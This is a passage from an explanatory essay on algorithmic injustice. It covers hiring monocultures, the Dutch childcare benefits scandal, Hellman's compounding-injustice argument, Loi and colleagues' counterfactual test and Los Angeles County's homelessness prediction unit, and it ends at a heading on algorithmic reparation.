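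Competition between vendors helps only to the extent that their models differ. If the employers used two independent models between them, 25 per cent of applicants would be rejected by every employer, and with four models about 6 per cent would be. The market is fairly concentrated. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) notes that by May 2023 more than 60 per cent of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue.

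Some economic theory suggests that employers' use of a shared model may matter less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes an argument by Peng and Garg that a shared model can benefit applicants on average. Applicants who pass get several offers and more power to choose, while employers still hire about as many workers as before. In the example, the 500 successful applicants can take only one job each, so employers with empty posts must reconsider people they rejected. This is a good reply to the claim that shared models destroy jobs, but it offers less reassurance about the people at the bottom of the common ranking, who get whatever jobs the others leave.

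### Is an arbitrary rejection a wrong?

In 2022, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman asked what is wrong with this kind of exclusion. They begin by arguing that a single rejection does not wrong an applicant merely because it is arbitrary. They call a method arbitrary if the evidence suggests that it serves the employer's own aims badly. An employer who interviewed only people with purple shoelaces would be foolish, but applicants have no right to have a private firm pursue its profits efficiently. If the firm had promised to use other criteria, or rejected people because of their race, it would wrong them, but the wrong would lie in the broken promise or the discrimination.

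Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary hiring rule that is merely foolish in one office can become a wrong when it is applied across a labour market. When many employers use the same model, or models trained on the same data, the same people are rejected repeatedly and lose access to a large part of working life. An exclusion that broad needs a justification, whether one cares most about people's capabilities, their autonomy or their equal standing. An arbitrary rule has none, since it doesn't even serve the employers. Creel and Hellman add that even an accurate rule may not be justified, because an employer's profit may be too weak a reason to shut someone out of work altogether.

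Because the problem is repetition, they propose breaking it by adding randomness. For example, suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model finds all of them except Juan, and another, equally accurate, finds all except Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If each employer picks one of the two models at random, Juan and Alice each get through about half the time, and the employers lose no accuracy.

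The opening claim is least plausible when the decision-maker is not a private firm. A family that meets the conditions for a benefit has a right to it, so even one mistaken refusal by a welfare office wrongs the family. Among private employers, it is unclear who commits the wrong, since each does only what it would be entitled to do alone. Young's account of Sandy allows for injustice without a wrongdoer, but a further argument is needed to show who has to change anything. Adding chance also does little for people who are rejected everywhere because they are less suited to the work on offer. Their complaint is about a labour market that makes so much depend on a ranking.

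### How often models fail the same people

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with online games measuring traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. Between December 2018 and December 2022, its models assessed about 3.4 million people for 156 employers. Most employers had their own models, but these used the same stored game results, which applicants could update only every 330 days.

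The other evidence comes from experiments with language models. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions and then simulated employers that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten openly available models to choose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations, varying one candidate's name and graduation year to signal race, sex and age. They tested each model before and after post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and give better answers.

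| Study | Who counts as excluded | Expected from independent decisions | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | People who failed at all four positions they tried | about 3% | 10% |
| Kim and colleagues | People with no interview from any of 20 employers | 0.3% | about 20% |
| Bone and colleagues, before post-training | Candidates whom at least nine of ten models passed over | about 1% | 5.6% |
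| Bone and colleagues, after post-training | The same | about 1% | 17.3% |

The expected figures are products of average rejection rates, such as 0.75^20 for the 20 simulated employers. The 3 per cent is rough, because people who applied to four positions may have chosen stricter ones than average. Bommasani and colleagues made a better comparison, using the rejection rates of the positions themselves, and still found more people failing at every position they applied to than chance would produce. Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent failed at all of them, although that is only about 21 people.

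In an earlier experiment, economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies that used a mixture of people and software. Rejections there, by contrast, clustered no more than chance predicts. The pymetrics applicants weren't permanently locked out, however. When the researchers ran 939 of them through 495 of the vendor's models, even the least successful person passed 52. But applicants would need about 25 applications, instead of 10, to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1 per cent.

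Some of this agreement reflects good judgement, as when ten models all choose the candidate with the right skills over another. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of who would have done the job well, so they can't separate shared errors from shared accuracy. Bone and colleagues can do so up to a point. After post-training, their models gave more weight to skills and job titles, which probably accounts for most of the rise in exclusion. Shared bias made this exclusion unequal, affecting 20.1 per cent of older candidates and 14.5 per cent of younger ones, and bias against older candidates grew in eight of the ten models. The models were fairly small and the profiles tidy, so these percentages may not apply to the systems employers use.

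Wrong answers are better evidence of how alike two models are, because accurate models agree on right answers anyway. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when different companies had built them. Breaking up a dominant vendor may therefore help less than it would if models erred independently, and more accurate models may not help either.

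The pymetrics records also showed a more familiar inequality, between racial groups. Across all positions, Black applicants passed 52.5 per cent of the time and White applicants 58.3 per cent, a gap that American regulators would normally accept. In 10.6 per cent of positions, however, Black applicants passed at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications were for those positions.

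### Groups without a name

The people whom every employer rejects may have nothing in common except how a model classifies their data. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), the Oxford legal scholar Sandra Wachter describes how algorithms sort people into categories such as dog owners, sad teenagers or users of a certain web browser, and into others that have no ordinary description. Discrimination law mostly protects a fixed list of traits such as race, sex and age, so someone who is denied a loan because of their browser usually has no claim. Wachter argues that these new categories can be as hard to escape as the traits on the list, because people don't know which details count against them and can't change those details.

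Whether such a group can suffer structural injustice in Young's sense depends on what she meant by a group. Silva reads Young's social groups as categories that people recognise and that affect how others treat their members. Himmelreich and Lim likewise tie structural injustice to "particular nameable groups", though elsewhere they say only that it usually attaches to recognised categories. But Sandy's case doesn't seem to depend on her belonging to a named group. She shares a position in the housing market with others at risk of losing their homes, and most of them will never meet.

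If a shared position is enough to make people a group, nameless groups can qualify, but the requirements should be strict. Otherwise any collection of unlucky people would count. A sensible requirement is that a stable rule would treat anyone with similar data the same way, and that the result is serious deprivation or domination. People whom most lenders refuse for years because of one obscure pattern in their data might meet it, but people whom one model rejects this month and accepts after its next update would not.

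Whether a group has a name matters in practice, even if it doesn't matter to the definition. Silva's remedy depends on people recognising one another as victims of the same treatment. Women whom Amazon's tool had marked down could at least have compared their experiences as women, but people with an unusual pattern of mouse movements have no reason to look for each other.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

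The Dutch state created a group of this kind, mostly out of ordinary parents. Its tax administration pays families an allowance towards childcare costs. It pays in advance, based on estimates of each family's income and hours of care, and settles the account later, so corrections are common. After a widely reported fraud by a Bulgarian gang came to light in 2013, politicians wanted the tax administration to be strict.

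From that year the office used a risk-scoring model trained on past applications to predict which new ones were likely to contain errors. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores, but nobody told them why those applications had scored high. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

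The recovery rules then turned small errors into ruinous debts. If parents could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs, the office reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A mother who had received €10,000 and fallen €100 short on her share could owe the full €10,000. Officials also marked many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from a repayment plan based on what they could afford.

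Appeals gave families little protection. The office often asked for more documents without saying which were missing. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Families lost savings, jobs and homes. Low-income and immigrant families were heavily over-represented among them.

A small calculation helps to separate the algorithm's effect from the law's. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 parents, 10 per cent of each group have made a €100 mistake, and the office has time for 200 checks. If it divides the checks equally, it finds ten mistakes in each group. If a biased model sends 150 checks to one group and 50 to the other, it finds 15 and five. Either way, the 20 families together owe €2,000 under a proportionate rule and €200,000, or €10,000 each, under the all-or-nothing rule. The biased model makes one group owe three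 times as much as the other, and the law multiplies every family's debt by a hundred. A less biased model, of the kind Amsterdam later tried to build for welfare, would have spread these debts more evenly without reducing any of them, and a more accurate one would have ruined more families by finding more mistakes.

The model did not select all the victims. In the case that exposed the affair, investigators stopped the allowances of about 300 families simply because they used a childminding agency in Eindhoven that the investigators suspected of fraud. The shared agency also gave these parents a way to find one another, which a nameless group usually lacks. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, was married to the man who ran the agency and saw that one family after another was receiving the same letters.

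Lee-Stronach, in *Liberalism and Automated Injustice*, describes how such systems can go wrong before anyone chooses an algorithm. The example is a welfare department that automatically issues debt notices without giving details of the calculation or any way to challenge it. If the department's goal is to recover as much as possible from people it believes it has overpaid, failing to notify an overpaid person counts as an error, but sending someone a notice by mistake carries no weight. The surest way to avoid missing anyone would then be to send everyone a notice. The Dutch case had a further fault. Many parents did have a gap in their paperwork, and for them the injustice lay in the size of the penalty for a trivial mistake.

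The injustice was also avoidable in McKeown's sense. In 2017 the tax office's legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote that the office had acted wrongly towards the Eindhoven parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on her advice. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax office. The government resigned the following month.

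Nearly 70,000 parents had applied for compensation when registration closed at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Each receives at least €30,000. Parents who lost more need a further assessment, and in 2025 many were still waiting for the result.

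## When a system relies on facts produced by injustice

Many of the records that algorithmic systems use are correct. A tenant may in fact have missed two payments, a job applicant may lack the training, and one district may have had more burglaries than the next. Better data would not change such facts, even where an earlier injustice produced them. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman has made the best-known argument that decision-makers should still hesitate before holding such facts against anyone.

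### Compounding injustice

Hellman's argument, in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), has five steps:

1. A person has suffered an injustice.
2. A decision-maker takes that injustice, or one of its immediate effects, as a reason to disadvantage the person.
3. The disadvantage adds to the harm of the injustice or entrenches it.
4. A decision-maker who worsens an injustice in this way bears some responsibility for the worsening.
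5. So the decision-maker has a moral reason not to do it, which other reasons may outweigh.

The word "compound" applies in two senses. A compound is a mixture, and the eventual harm combines what the original wrongdoer did with what the decision-maker does. To compound something is also to make it worse. Someone who merely stands by does not compound an injustice, but may have other duties.

The phrase about immediate effects matters because few decision-makers rely on a past wrong itself. Hellman imagines Aliyah, whose school was bad because the state distributed funding unjustly. An employer rejects her because she lacks skills. Hellman holds the employer less responsible than the state, but still responsible, because it chose which skills to require and how much weight to give them in a society where everyone knows that some schools are underfunded.

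Collecting more kinds of data may not help. In another of Hellman's examples, Darnell earns little because employers discriminate against Black applicants. A lender worries about relying on income, so it trains a model that uses credit history, health and marital status instead. But low pay may have damaged Darnell's credit and his prospects of marrying, and the stress of discrimination may have damaged his health. The new model could therefore still put him at a disadvantage because of the same discrimination. Hellman still wants lenders to look for better predictors, because some might help people whom banks have shut out get credit.

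Courts faced this problem long before machine learning. Hellman's earlier paper, *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, draws on a 1969 American ruling against a seniority system that kept Black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs. Even accurate seniority records could carry earlier discrimination forward, and the court allowed that effect only where safety and efficiency required it.

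### Amy's life insurance

Amy's partner has abused her, so she is more likely to die in the coming year than a similar woman who has not been abused. An insurer that sets prices by risk will charge Amy more. Leaving her partner would not lower her price, because women who leave are at especially high risk. The abuse then costs her money as well as endangering her, because the insurer uses it as a reason to charge her more.

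The insurer also has a reason to take abuse into account, since it can't stay in business if it pays out more than it collects. Some invented figures help show how strong that reason is. Suppose 1,000 women each want a policy that pays $100,000. For 980 of them, the risk of dying within the year is 1 in 1,000, and for the 20 who have suffered abuse, it is 3 in 1,000. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a price based on risk would be $100 for each of the 980 and $300 for each of the 20. A single price for everyone would be $104. Amy and the other 19 abused women would each save $196, and the 980 would each pay $4 more.

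An insurer can't easily do this alone. A competitor that asked about abuse could offer the 980 their old price of $100, and as they left, the price for those who stayed would climb back towards $300. Hellman concludes that this may require a law binding every insurer, and many American states have passed one.

Hellman thinks the reason against compounding injustice is strong enough to decide Amy's case. Her verdict is easy to accept, but the case doesn't test the principle on its own, because one could defend the same law by its consequences alone. A woman who knows that a record of abuse will raise her premiums has a motive to hide the abuse from doctors and the police.

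### Does the argument condemn too much?

In an unequal society, nearly every fact an employer or a lender wants to know about an applicant is partly an effect of injustice. A hospital that turns down a badly trained surgeon may be compounding the injustice of a bad medical school. If compounding injustice were forbidden, it's hard to see which decisions would still be allowed.

Hellman replies that the argument gives a reason against relying on such facts, not a prohibition. Suppose a woman's violent partner was abused when he was young. Leaving him adds to the harm he suffered, but she is still allowed to leave because staying is dangerous. His history matters too, and may be a reason to give him time to get help.

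Hellman also grants that in hiring and lending, the reason against compounding injustice may help only people who fall just short. The bank that scored the tenant breaks even at a repayment chance of about 0.83. It would lose an average of $32 on an applicant at 0.82 and $272 on an applicant at 0.72. If discrimination explains both shortfalls, that reason might justify the smaller loss but not the larger. This makes the principle believable but rather weak, since the people whom injustice has hurt most will often be furthest below the cut-off.

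Another objection is that responding to true facts is not wrong. On this view, the employers who discriminated against Darnell wronged him, but a lender who correctly judges that he may default does not. In the published version of the paper, Hellman (2023) distinguishes two ways injustice gets into data. Biased managers may underrate women's work, in which case more accurate data would help. Bad schools may also really leave people with fewer skills. More accurate data would not change that, and acting on the data may still compound the injustice.

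The objection does seem right about beliefs. Amy's insurer makes no mistake in believing that she is at higher risk. But the belief doesn't fix the price, as the $104 policy shows, and the insurer has to answer for the price. (Hellman's conclusion, that there is a reason against the higher price, leaves open whether every contribution to an injustice is itself a wrong.)

The political philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that Hellman has found the right principle. He proposes several amendments to it in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, and in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* he argues that some of its appeal comes from a different duty, which he calls the proportionality duty. We can test where the appeal comes from by changing only the origin of the disadvantage. Suppose Beth has the same risk of dying as Amy, but because of an inherited heart condition.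 If charging Beth $300 seems just as bad, then sympathy for people with bad prospects may explain the judgement about Amy too, and the injustice may add nothing.

Hellman considers a similar case, in which a prisoner is less likely to get parole because his father and brother are also in prison, and allows that there may be a reason not to compound misfortune as well as injustice. This concession is more damaging than Hellman suggests, because the argument depends on that reason being at least somewhat stronger when the disadvantage began with a wrong.

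It is also hard to know what caused a correlation. A lender can see that women in its data earn less than men, but not how much of the gap is due to discrimination. Hellman answers that people always have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason to avoid compounding injustice is stronger the more likely it is that injustice is the cause. Lawmakers may want more certainty than a single lender needs.

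### Which cases are alike?

Hellman looks at what a decision does to the victim, while Annette Zimmermann and Chad Lee-Stronach, in *Proceed with Caution* (2022), look at the procedure behind it. A just procedure treats like cases alike, so the people who run it have to know which cases are alike. Suppose two women have identical payment records, each with three missed payments. One was travelling and forgot, and the other had been fired for being pregnant. Whether they are alike for the purposes of a loan depends partly on how injustice shaped their records, and Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach hold that an algorithmic system can't settle the question on its own.

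They conclude that people who use such a system under unjust conditions must not simply believe its scores. Users should work out for themselves which similarities matter and, when unsure, suspend judgement and look for more information.

A bank could record why each payment was late and add the reasons to its model, but somebody would still have to decide beforehand which reasons matter. A more serious problem is that this person may judge poorly, as Angelova and colleagues found with most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm. Even if a just procedure requires human deliberation, most offices could still do it badly.

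Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), take background injustice into account when weighing errors. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti's *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) summarises their principle as follows: an algorithm is just only if nobody could improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. Suppose a model is right about 90 per cent of an advantaged group and 70 per cent of a disadvantaged one. If a redesign would change the figures to 86 and 80, the disadvantaged group would gain ten points and the advantaged group would lose four, so keeping the old model looks unjust. If the redesign would change them to 80 and 74, the disadvantaged group would gain only four points and the advantaged group would lose ten, which looks disproportionate.

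Lazar and Stone think that whether the second exchange is disproportionate depends on the society. The worse the background injustice, the more a given gap in performance matters, and the more we should be willing to give up to close it. A gap also matters more if structural injustice caused it than if it came from harmless differences in how people live.

### Crime records and cameras

Loi and colleagues think all these views overlook something, which they illustrate with two policing systems. One uses records of past crimes to forecast where crimes will happen and sends extra patrols there. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, it searches footage from nearby cameras for suspects and directs officers to the scene.

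In a segregated city, both systems send the police mostly to the same minority neighbourhoods. Loi and colleagues cite an estimate that violent crime is on average five times as common in Black American neighbourhoods as in White ones. Under either system, residents who have done nothing wrong face more stops, more searches and a higher risk that an officer will shoot them. Yet the forecasts seem less fair than the cameras, partly because patrols can generate the records that justify more patrols. Loi and colleagues think there is also a more fundamental difference.

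Statistical measures don't explain why the forecasts seem worse than the cameras, because both systems make more of their mistakes in minority neighbourhoods. If the forecasts make more mistakes overall, the police could require a stronger forecast before sending anyone, until the error rates matched, and the forecasts would still seem worse. Tracing the influence of race doesn't explain the difference either, because segregation and decades of low investment mean that race affects where both systems send officers. Under Lazar and Stone's principle, the weight of a gap depends on the surrounding society, but both systems operate in the same society, so the principle doesn't distinguish them.

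Loi and colleagues also consider two ideas from the debate about statistical evidence in court. The first is that forecasts might fail to respect people as agents who can choose what to do. But these forecasts are about places. Also, predicting a person's behaviour from stress hormones would bypass choice just as much as predicting it from a postcode, yet it seems less objectionable. The second is that cameras might be better because what they record depends on whether a crime happens, while the forecast would be the same either way. But people don't object when the police send officers to a busy station or a large protest before anything has happened.

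Loi and colleagues argue that both systems compound injustice in Hellman's sense, because segregation and bad schools led to more crime, and the police response then burdens the same neighbourhoods. This may be too quick, because Hellman's second step requires a decision-maker to act on the injustice or its immediate effects. A police force that sends patrols because of a district's history comes closer to doing that than one that answers a call about a single robbery. Hellman could therefore say that the forecasts compound injustice more directly, although "immediate" is too vague to support much of a distinction.

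### The four-step test

Loi and colleagues locate the difference in what makes the evidence informative. Footage of a robbery would show who did it in a just society too. Past crime figures tell the police where to go largely because injustice concentrated crime in certain places. Evidence has counterfactual independence if it would still be informative in a world without the relevant injustice. To test for this, one takes four steps:

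1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence informative about the outcome.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a nearby world without the unjust mechanism, and work out whether the evidence would still be informative there.
4. If it would, the evidence passes, and otherwise it fails.

In a segregated American city, the history behind crime records might begin with redlining, the old practice of marking minority districts as bad risks for mortgages. Redlining deepened segregation, investors stayed away, schools lost money, jobs became scarce, and poverty and crime followed. Without these injustices, a district's past crime would probably be much less useful for predicting its future crime, so a system that uses the records relies on facts produced by injustice.

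Crime records from an entertainment district pass the test, because crowds, cash and alcohol would attract thieves in any society. So do several break-ins on one block over a few nights, which are good evidence that the burglars will return. Loi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to tools that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Prior arrests, address and employment probably fail the test, while a credible threat made during the crime passes.

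Evidence will often depend only partly on injustice. Suppose one district has 500 crimes a year and another has 100. If each would have had 200 in a just city, crime records in that city would not help anyone choose between them. But if the first would have had 300 because it contains the main railway station, and the second 200, the records would keep part of their value. Loi and colleagues reject evidence whose value depends "at least in part" on unjust policies, which would rule out the first district's records despite the station. It seems better to be more cautious the more the evidence depends on injustice.

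The test also misses one of the best-known unfair systems, in which a hospital used a model that predicted spending and treated low spending as a sign of low need. That inference relies on the fact that healthy people use less care, which is not unjust. Spending would be an even better guide to illness in a society where everyone could get treatment. Past spending therefore passes the test, although it was misleading about Black patients in the actual hospital. Because the test only identifies evidence that works because of injustice, an auditor needs a separate check for evidence that injustice has made unreliable.

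### Three patients

Loi and colleagues use health care cases to show what the test adds to Hellman's account. In each case, a clinic has too little of a costly drug and uses an algorithm to predict who will benefit.

One patient has a gene variant that stops the body from processing the drug properly. The variant would have the same effect in a just world, so it passes the test, and the clinic may give the drug to someone whom it will help more. (Researchers still have a duty to look for treatments that suit people with the variant.)

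Another patient has type 2 diabetes, which also makes the drug work less well. Injustice may have helped to cause the diabetes, through bad food, polluted surroundings or a lack of preventive care. But diabetes would make the drug less effective in any society, even one where fewer poor people had it. The evidence therefore passes the test, and Loi and colleagues think the clinic may use it.

The last patient has a low income and unstable housing. The drug would work as well in this patient's body as in anyone else's, but people without a settled home miss follow-up appointments and have nowhere to store medicine. If access to housing and transport were fair, unstable housing would no longer predict failure, because few people would live that way and those who did could still get to the clinic. The evidence therefore depends on injustice, and refusing the drug on this basis would be harder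 to defend than refusing it because of diabetes.

Refusing the drug compounds an injustice in both the diabetes case and the housing case, as Loi and colleagues accept, so Hellman's principle does not distinguish between them. They add that the cases differ in practice because the clinic can reduce the effect of unstable housing on treatment. Suppose a course of the drug costs $10,000 and works for 60 per cent of patients with stable housing and 40 per cent of those without. If spending $1,500 on transport, storage and a case worker raises the second figure to 58 per cent, the reason for refusing them almost disappears. The same support would not make the drug work better in patients with diabetes.

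This practical difference may matter more than the test. Suppose the drug works badly in malnourished patients, and a month of free meals would fix that. Malnutrition would weaken the drug in a just world too, so the evidence passes the test. But turning away a malnourished patient seems about as bad as turning away the patient with nowhere to live. In both cases, the clinic could cheaply remove the obstacle.

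### Evidence for punishing and evidence for helping

The housing case leads Loi and colleagues to what they call a reversal. When evidence fails the test, that counts against using it punitively, to impose burdens or sanctions, but in favour of using it supportively, to direct money, care or other help. If people in certain neighbourhoods develop diabetes more often because of past and present injustice, an algorithm that identifies them for a prevention programme makes good use of tainted evidence. A city that knows where crime is concentrated can install street lights and pay for mediators there instead of sending more patrols.

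Loi and colleagues describe their principle as a filter, which adds restrictions only when evidence fails it. A blood alcohol reading passes because it means the same in any society, so a state may use it to suspend a driver's licence or to offer treatment.

The distinction between punishing and helping is less clear than the principle requires. Loi and colleagues admit that police officers can be either a threat or good neighbours, depending on how they behave. When places are scarce, helping one person also means refusing another. Suppose two people have the same risk of diabetes, one because of pollution and the other because of an inherited condition, and a prevention programme has one place left. The reversal gives an extra reason to help the first. Some people will welcome that as a kind of repair, while others will think that people at equal risk deserve an equal chance.

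### Can anyone know what a just world would be like?

The test depends on claims about a society that nobody has seen. A critic could add that injustice has shaped so much of social life that we can't form a definite idea of society without it. The scholars Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann have made a related objection to asking how an algorithm would treat someone if only their race were different. Race affects where people live, study and work, so other things would change too.

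Loi and colleagues answer that their test removes an unjust process, such as redlining, and leaves race unchanged. They also think that many mechanisms plainly don't depend on injustice, such as camera optics, the way a body processes a drug and crowd behaviour. We can be confident, without a full description of a just society, that witnesses in it would still notice a man running from a shop. We can be nearly as confident that in a country without segregation or racial gaps in wealth, a postcode would do little to predict whether someone repays a loan.

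That test works well at the extremes but badly in the middle, where many of the hard cases are. A criminal record predicts reoffending partly because the police stop some people more than others, and partly because people leaving prison return to places with few jobs. But some people would probably offend repeatedly in any society. Loi and colleagues say only that the link "could well disappear". Hellman's approach to uncertainty suits such cases better than a pass-or-fail test. Under her approach, the more likely it is that injustice explains the link, the stronger the reason against punishing people based on it.

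### Predicting homelessness in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit is an example of this reversal. Since 2021 it has used prediction to look for people who are about to lose their homes and offer them help beforehand. *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit*, by Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues (2025), describes how it works. The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, built a model that scores people who have recently used county services and still have somewhere to live. Staff then phone people from the high-risk list. Nobody has to apply or show an eviction notice, so the unit can reach people who are sleeping on a relative's sofa and would never have asked for help.

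Those who enrol get a case worker for four to six months and an average of $6,469 towards rent, bills, car repairs or debts. The programme costs a little over $12,000 per household. It has fewer places than people on the list, so staff choose at random whom to contact, according to a California Policy Lab (2024) presentation. By using a lottery, the county also avoids ranking people by how unjustly they came to be at risk.

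Dana Vanderford, who leads the unit, told LAist that frequent arrests, emergency visits and psychiatric crisis holds may be signs that someone's housing is at risk. Such evidence probably partly fails the test. An arrest predicts homelessness because people can lose their jobs over it and landlords turn away people with a record. The police also do not treat people equally when deciding whom to arrest. A severe mental illness might make it harder to keep a home in any society, though much less so in one with enough cheap housing and treatment.

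The predictions are useful but far from certain. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that, in the data behind the model, 24 per cent of the people on the high-risk list became homeless, compared with 7 per cent of the whole sample. When the county offers help to people on the list who would not have become homeless, it spends some money on people who also have unusually high rates of hospital stays and early death. If a landlord bought the same list to screen tenants, 76 of every 100 people on it would lose a flat because of a wrong prediction.

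This difference in the consequences of mistakes explains much of the reversal's appeal, and it would exist even if injustice had nothing to do with the evidence. The origin of the evidence matters more in a decision that the California Policy Lab made about race. According to its summary report, *The Homelessness Prevention Unit*, the model failed to list 56 per cent of the Black people who became homeless, 63 per cent of the White people who did and 65 per cent of the Hispanic or Latino people who did. Error-rate parity would require closing that gap. The lab left it, on the grounds that discrimination and systemic racism have put Black people at greater risk of homelessness and that a correction would have meant choosing fewer of them.

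The reversal supports this decision for Black and White residents. It gives less guidance about Latino residents, who have also suffered discrimination and whom the model misses most often. They also fare worse at the next stage. Pilot figures from Blackwell and colleagues imply that about 28 per cent of the Black people whom staff tried to contact enrolled, compared with 18 per cent of White people and 16 per cent of Latino people. An audit of the model alone would have missed this difference, because it arises during telephone outreach.

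### Does the help work?

The best evidence so far comes from 1,620 people whom the unit tried to reach between May 2022 and February 2023. The unit enrolled 335 of them. Blackwell and colleagues followed all 1,620 for 18 months and adjusted for differences in age, sex, race, health, past homelessness and many other things.

| Within 18 months | Enrolled | Not enrolled (adjusted) | Statistically significant? |
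|---|---|---|---|
| Any record of homelessness | 26.6% | 30.9% | No |
| Used a shelter or street outreach | 1.8% | 6.2% | Yes |
| Emergency or inpatient visit | 15.2% | 16.6% | No |
| Mental health crisis care | 5.4% | 9.4% | Yes |
| Arrest leading to jail | 8.1% | 13.9% | Yes |

The report's headline finding is a 71 per cent fall in the use of shelters and street outreach. About six enrolled people used these services, compared with about 21 expected from the adjusted rate. The broader measure of homelessness, which is the main outcome in both the model and the official evaluation, fell by only 4.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Enrolled people had fewer arrests and mental health crises even before the programme began, so Blackwell and colleagues don't credit the programme with those differences.

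Enrolment was not random, either. Someone in the middle of an eviction is harder to reach by telephone and more likely to become homeless, so people who enrolled would have done better than those who didn't even if the programme had no effect. To partly address this, Blackwell and colleagues used the fact that managers had assigned cases to case workers more or less at random. People whose case worker was better at enrolling clients had better outcomes. This is encouraging, although such case workers may also be better at the rest of the job.

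A randomised trial began in February 2023, with results due in 2027. It compares everyone the unit tries to contact with people it leaves alone. Only about 35 per cent of those it tries to contact enrol, so if enrolling does lower homelessness by 4.3 points, the two groups will differ by only about 1.5 points (0.35 × 4.3). The trial needs to be large to detect a difference that small.

The county is keeping the programme going in the meantime, at a modest size. In February 2026, its homelessness department sent the county board a spending plan, *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Department of Homeless Services and Housing Measure A*, that proposed the same $6.3 million for the programme as the year before. Los Angeles County's *Homeless Policy Deputies Meeting Agenda* (2025) lists 300 places in both years. The spending plan proposed nothing for four other prevention schemes that had shared about $4.6 million,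 though a new regional agency has much larger sums for helping renters. Like the loan to Mandy in Kasirzadeh's example, the programme's help does not change rents.

### When help requires a file on everyone

To find people who have not asked for help, the county has to search people's records without a request from them. In 2022 the model used about 500 pieces of information from eight county agencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A computer model predicts who will become homeless in L.A.* (2022). The database behind it now links records from 11 agencies on millions of people, going back to 2010, including records of health care, mental health, benefits, arrests and probation. The lab tested its model on the files of 47,582 eligible people, nearly 70 for each of the roughly 700 households the programme serves a year.

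The researchers work with a copy of the data without names, but county staff must be able to match the list to real people to call them. In the pilot, 163 of the people staff reached declined, though they had no choice about being scored.

The obvious danger is that someone will later use the same data for enforcement. CalMatters (2025) found that arrests and citations for homelessness-related offences had risen sharply in cities around California. It also reported that at least 50 cities had passed new ordinances against encampments since the Supreme Court gave them more freedom to punish people for sleeping outside. The February 2026 plan would add more data to the county's database, such as federal income support and health records from outside the county system, and help cities use county data. This doesn't show that anyone has used the high-risk list to punish people, but a city that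 wanted to clear people from its pavements would plainly be interested in a list of residents who are likely to be sleeping outside within 18 months.

Loi and colleagues' principle counts against handing such a list to the police, because the evidence on it would fail the test and the use would be punitive. But the principle can't prevent the transfer, and because it applies to each use separately, it gives little guidance on whether to build a database that makes both uses easy. They set privacy aside even in their camera example. A county that accepts the reversal would therefore need its own rules: a legal bar on sharing scores with police, prosecutors and landlords, a limit on how long it keeps them, and no penalty for anyone who declines help.

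The county could also avoid scoring people by offering the programme to everyone who is eligible. Janey Rountree of the California Policy Lab told the *Los Angeles Times* in 2022 that there would never be enough money for that. Helping all 47,582 people in the test data, at about $12,000 each, would cost roughly $580 million, while the county's whole homelessness plan for 2026–27 totals $843 million.

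## Repairing past injustice: the kidney waiting list as a test

Since 2023, American transplant hospitals have tried to make up for a race-based formula that had held Black patients back on the kidney waiting list. This is repair in a stricter sense than Los Angeles's homelessness prevention program, because it responds to a particular wrong. Los Angeles offers rent money to people who are likely to become homeless, and they don't have to show that an injustice put them at risk.

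### Four kinds of repair

"Repair" can mean four things. An institution can stop doing harm. It can restore what identifiable people lost. It can direct resources to a group it has wronged, whether or not each member lost anything. Or it can change the rules that produced the loss. The Dutch tax administration, for example, could stop scoring parents by nationality, repay each family it ruined, pay for more help for immigrant families in general, or abolish the rule that turned a €100 shortfall into a €10,000 debt.

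These remedies require different knowledge. To change the right rule, officials need to know what caused the damage, but the tax office can stop using nationality without identifying any victims. To repay a family, it has to know what it took from them. It can help immigrant families in general without checking individual files, but some of the money will then go to families it never harmed, and some victims will get none.

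An institution can also do one of these things and neglect the rest. If a hospital changes its risk score to predict illness instead of cost, as Obermeyer's team proposed, it will pass over fewer sick Black patients, but the change does nothing for those it passed over in earlier years.

In his chapter on structural injustice and structural repair, Jonathan Wolff includes among the conditions for a structural injustice a mechanism that keeps the structure in place. This implies that structural repair has to change that mechanism. If Sandy's city compensated every family that lost its home but did nothing about the shortage of cheap flats, it would have new families to compensate every year. Building flats would address the shortage but would not compensate families who had already spent months in a shelter. The city would need to do both, but a limited budget might force it to choose.

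### Algorithmic reparation

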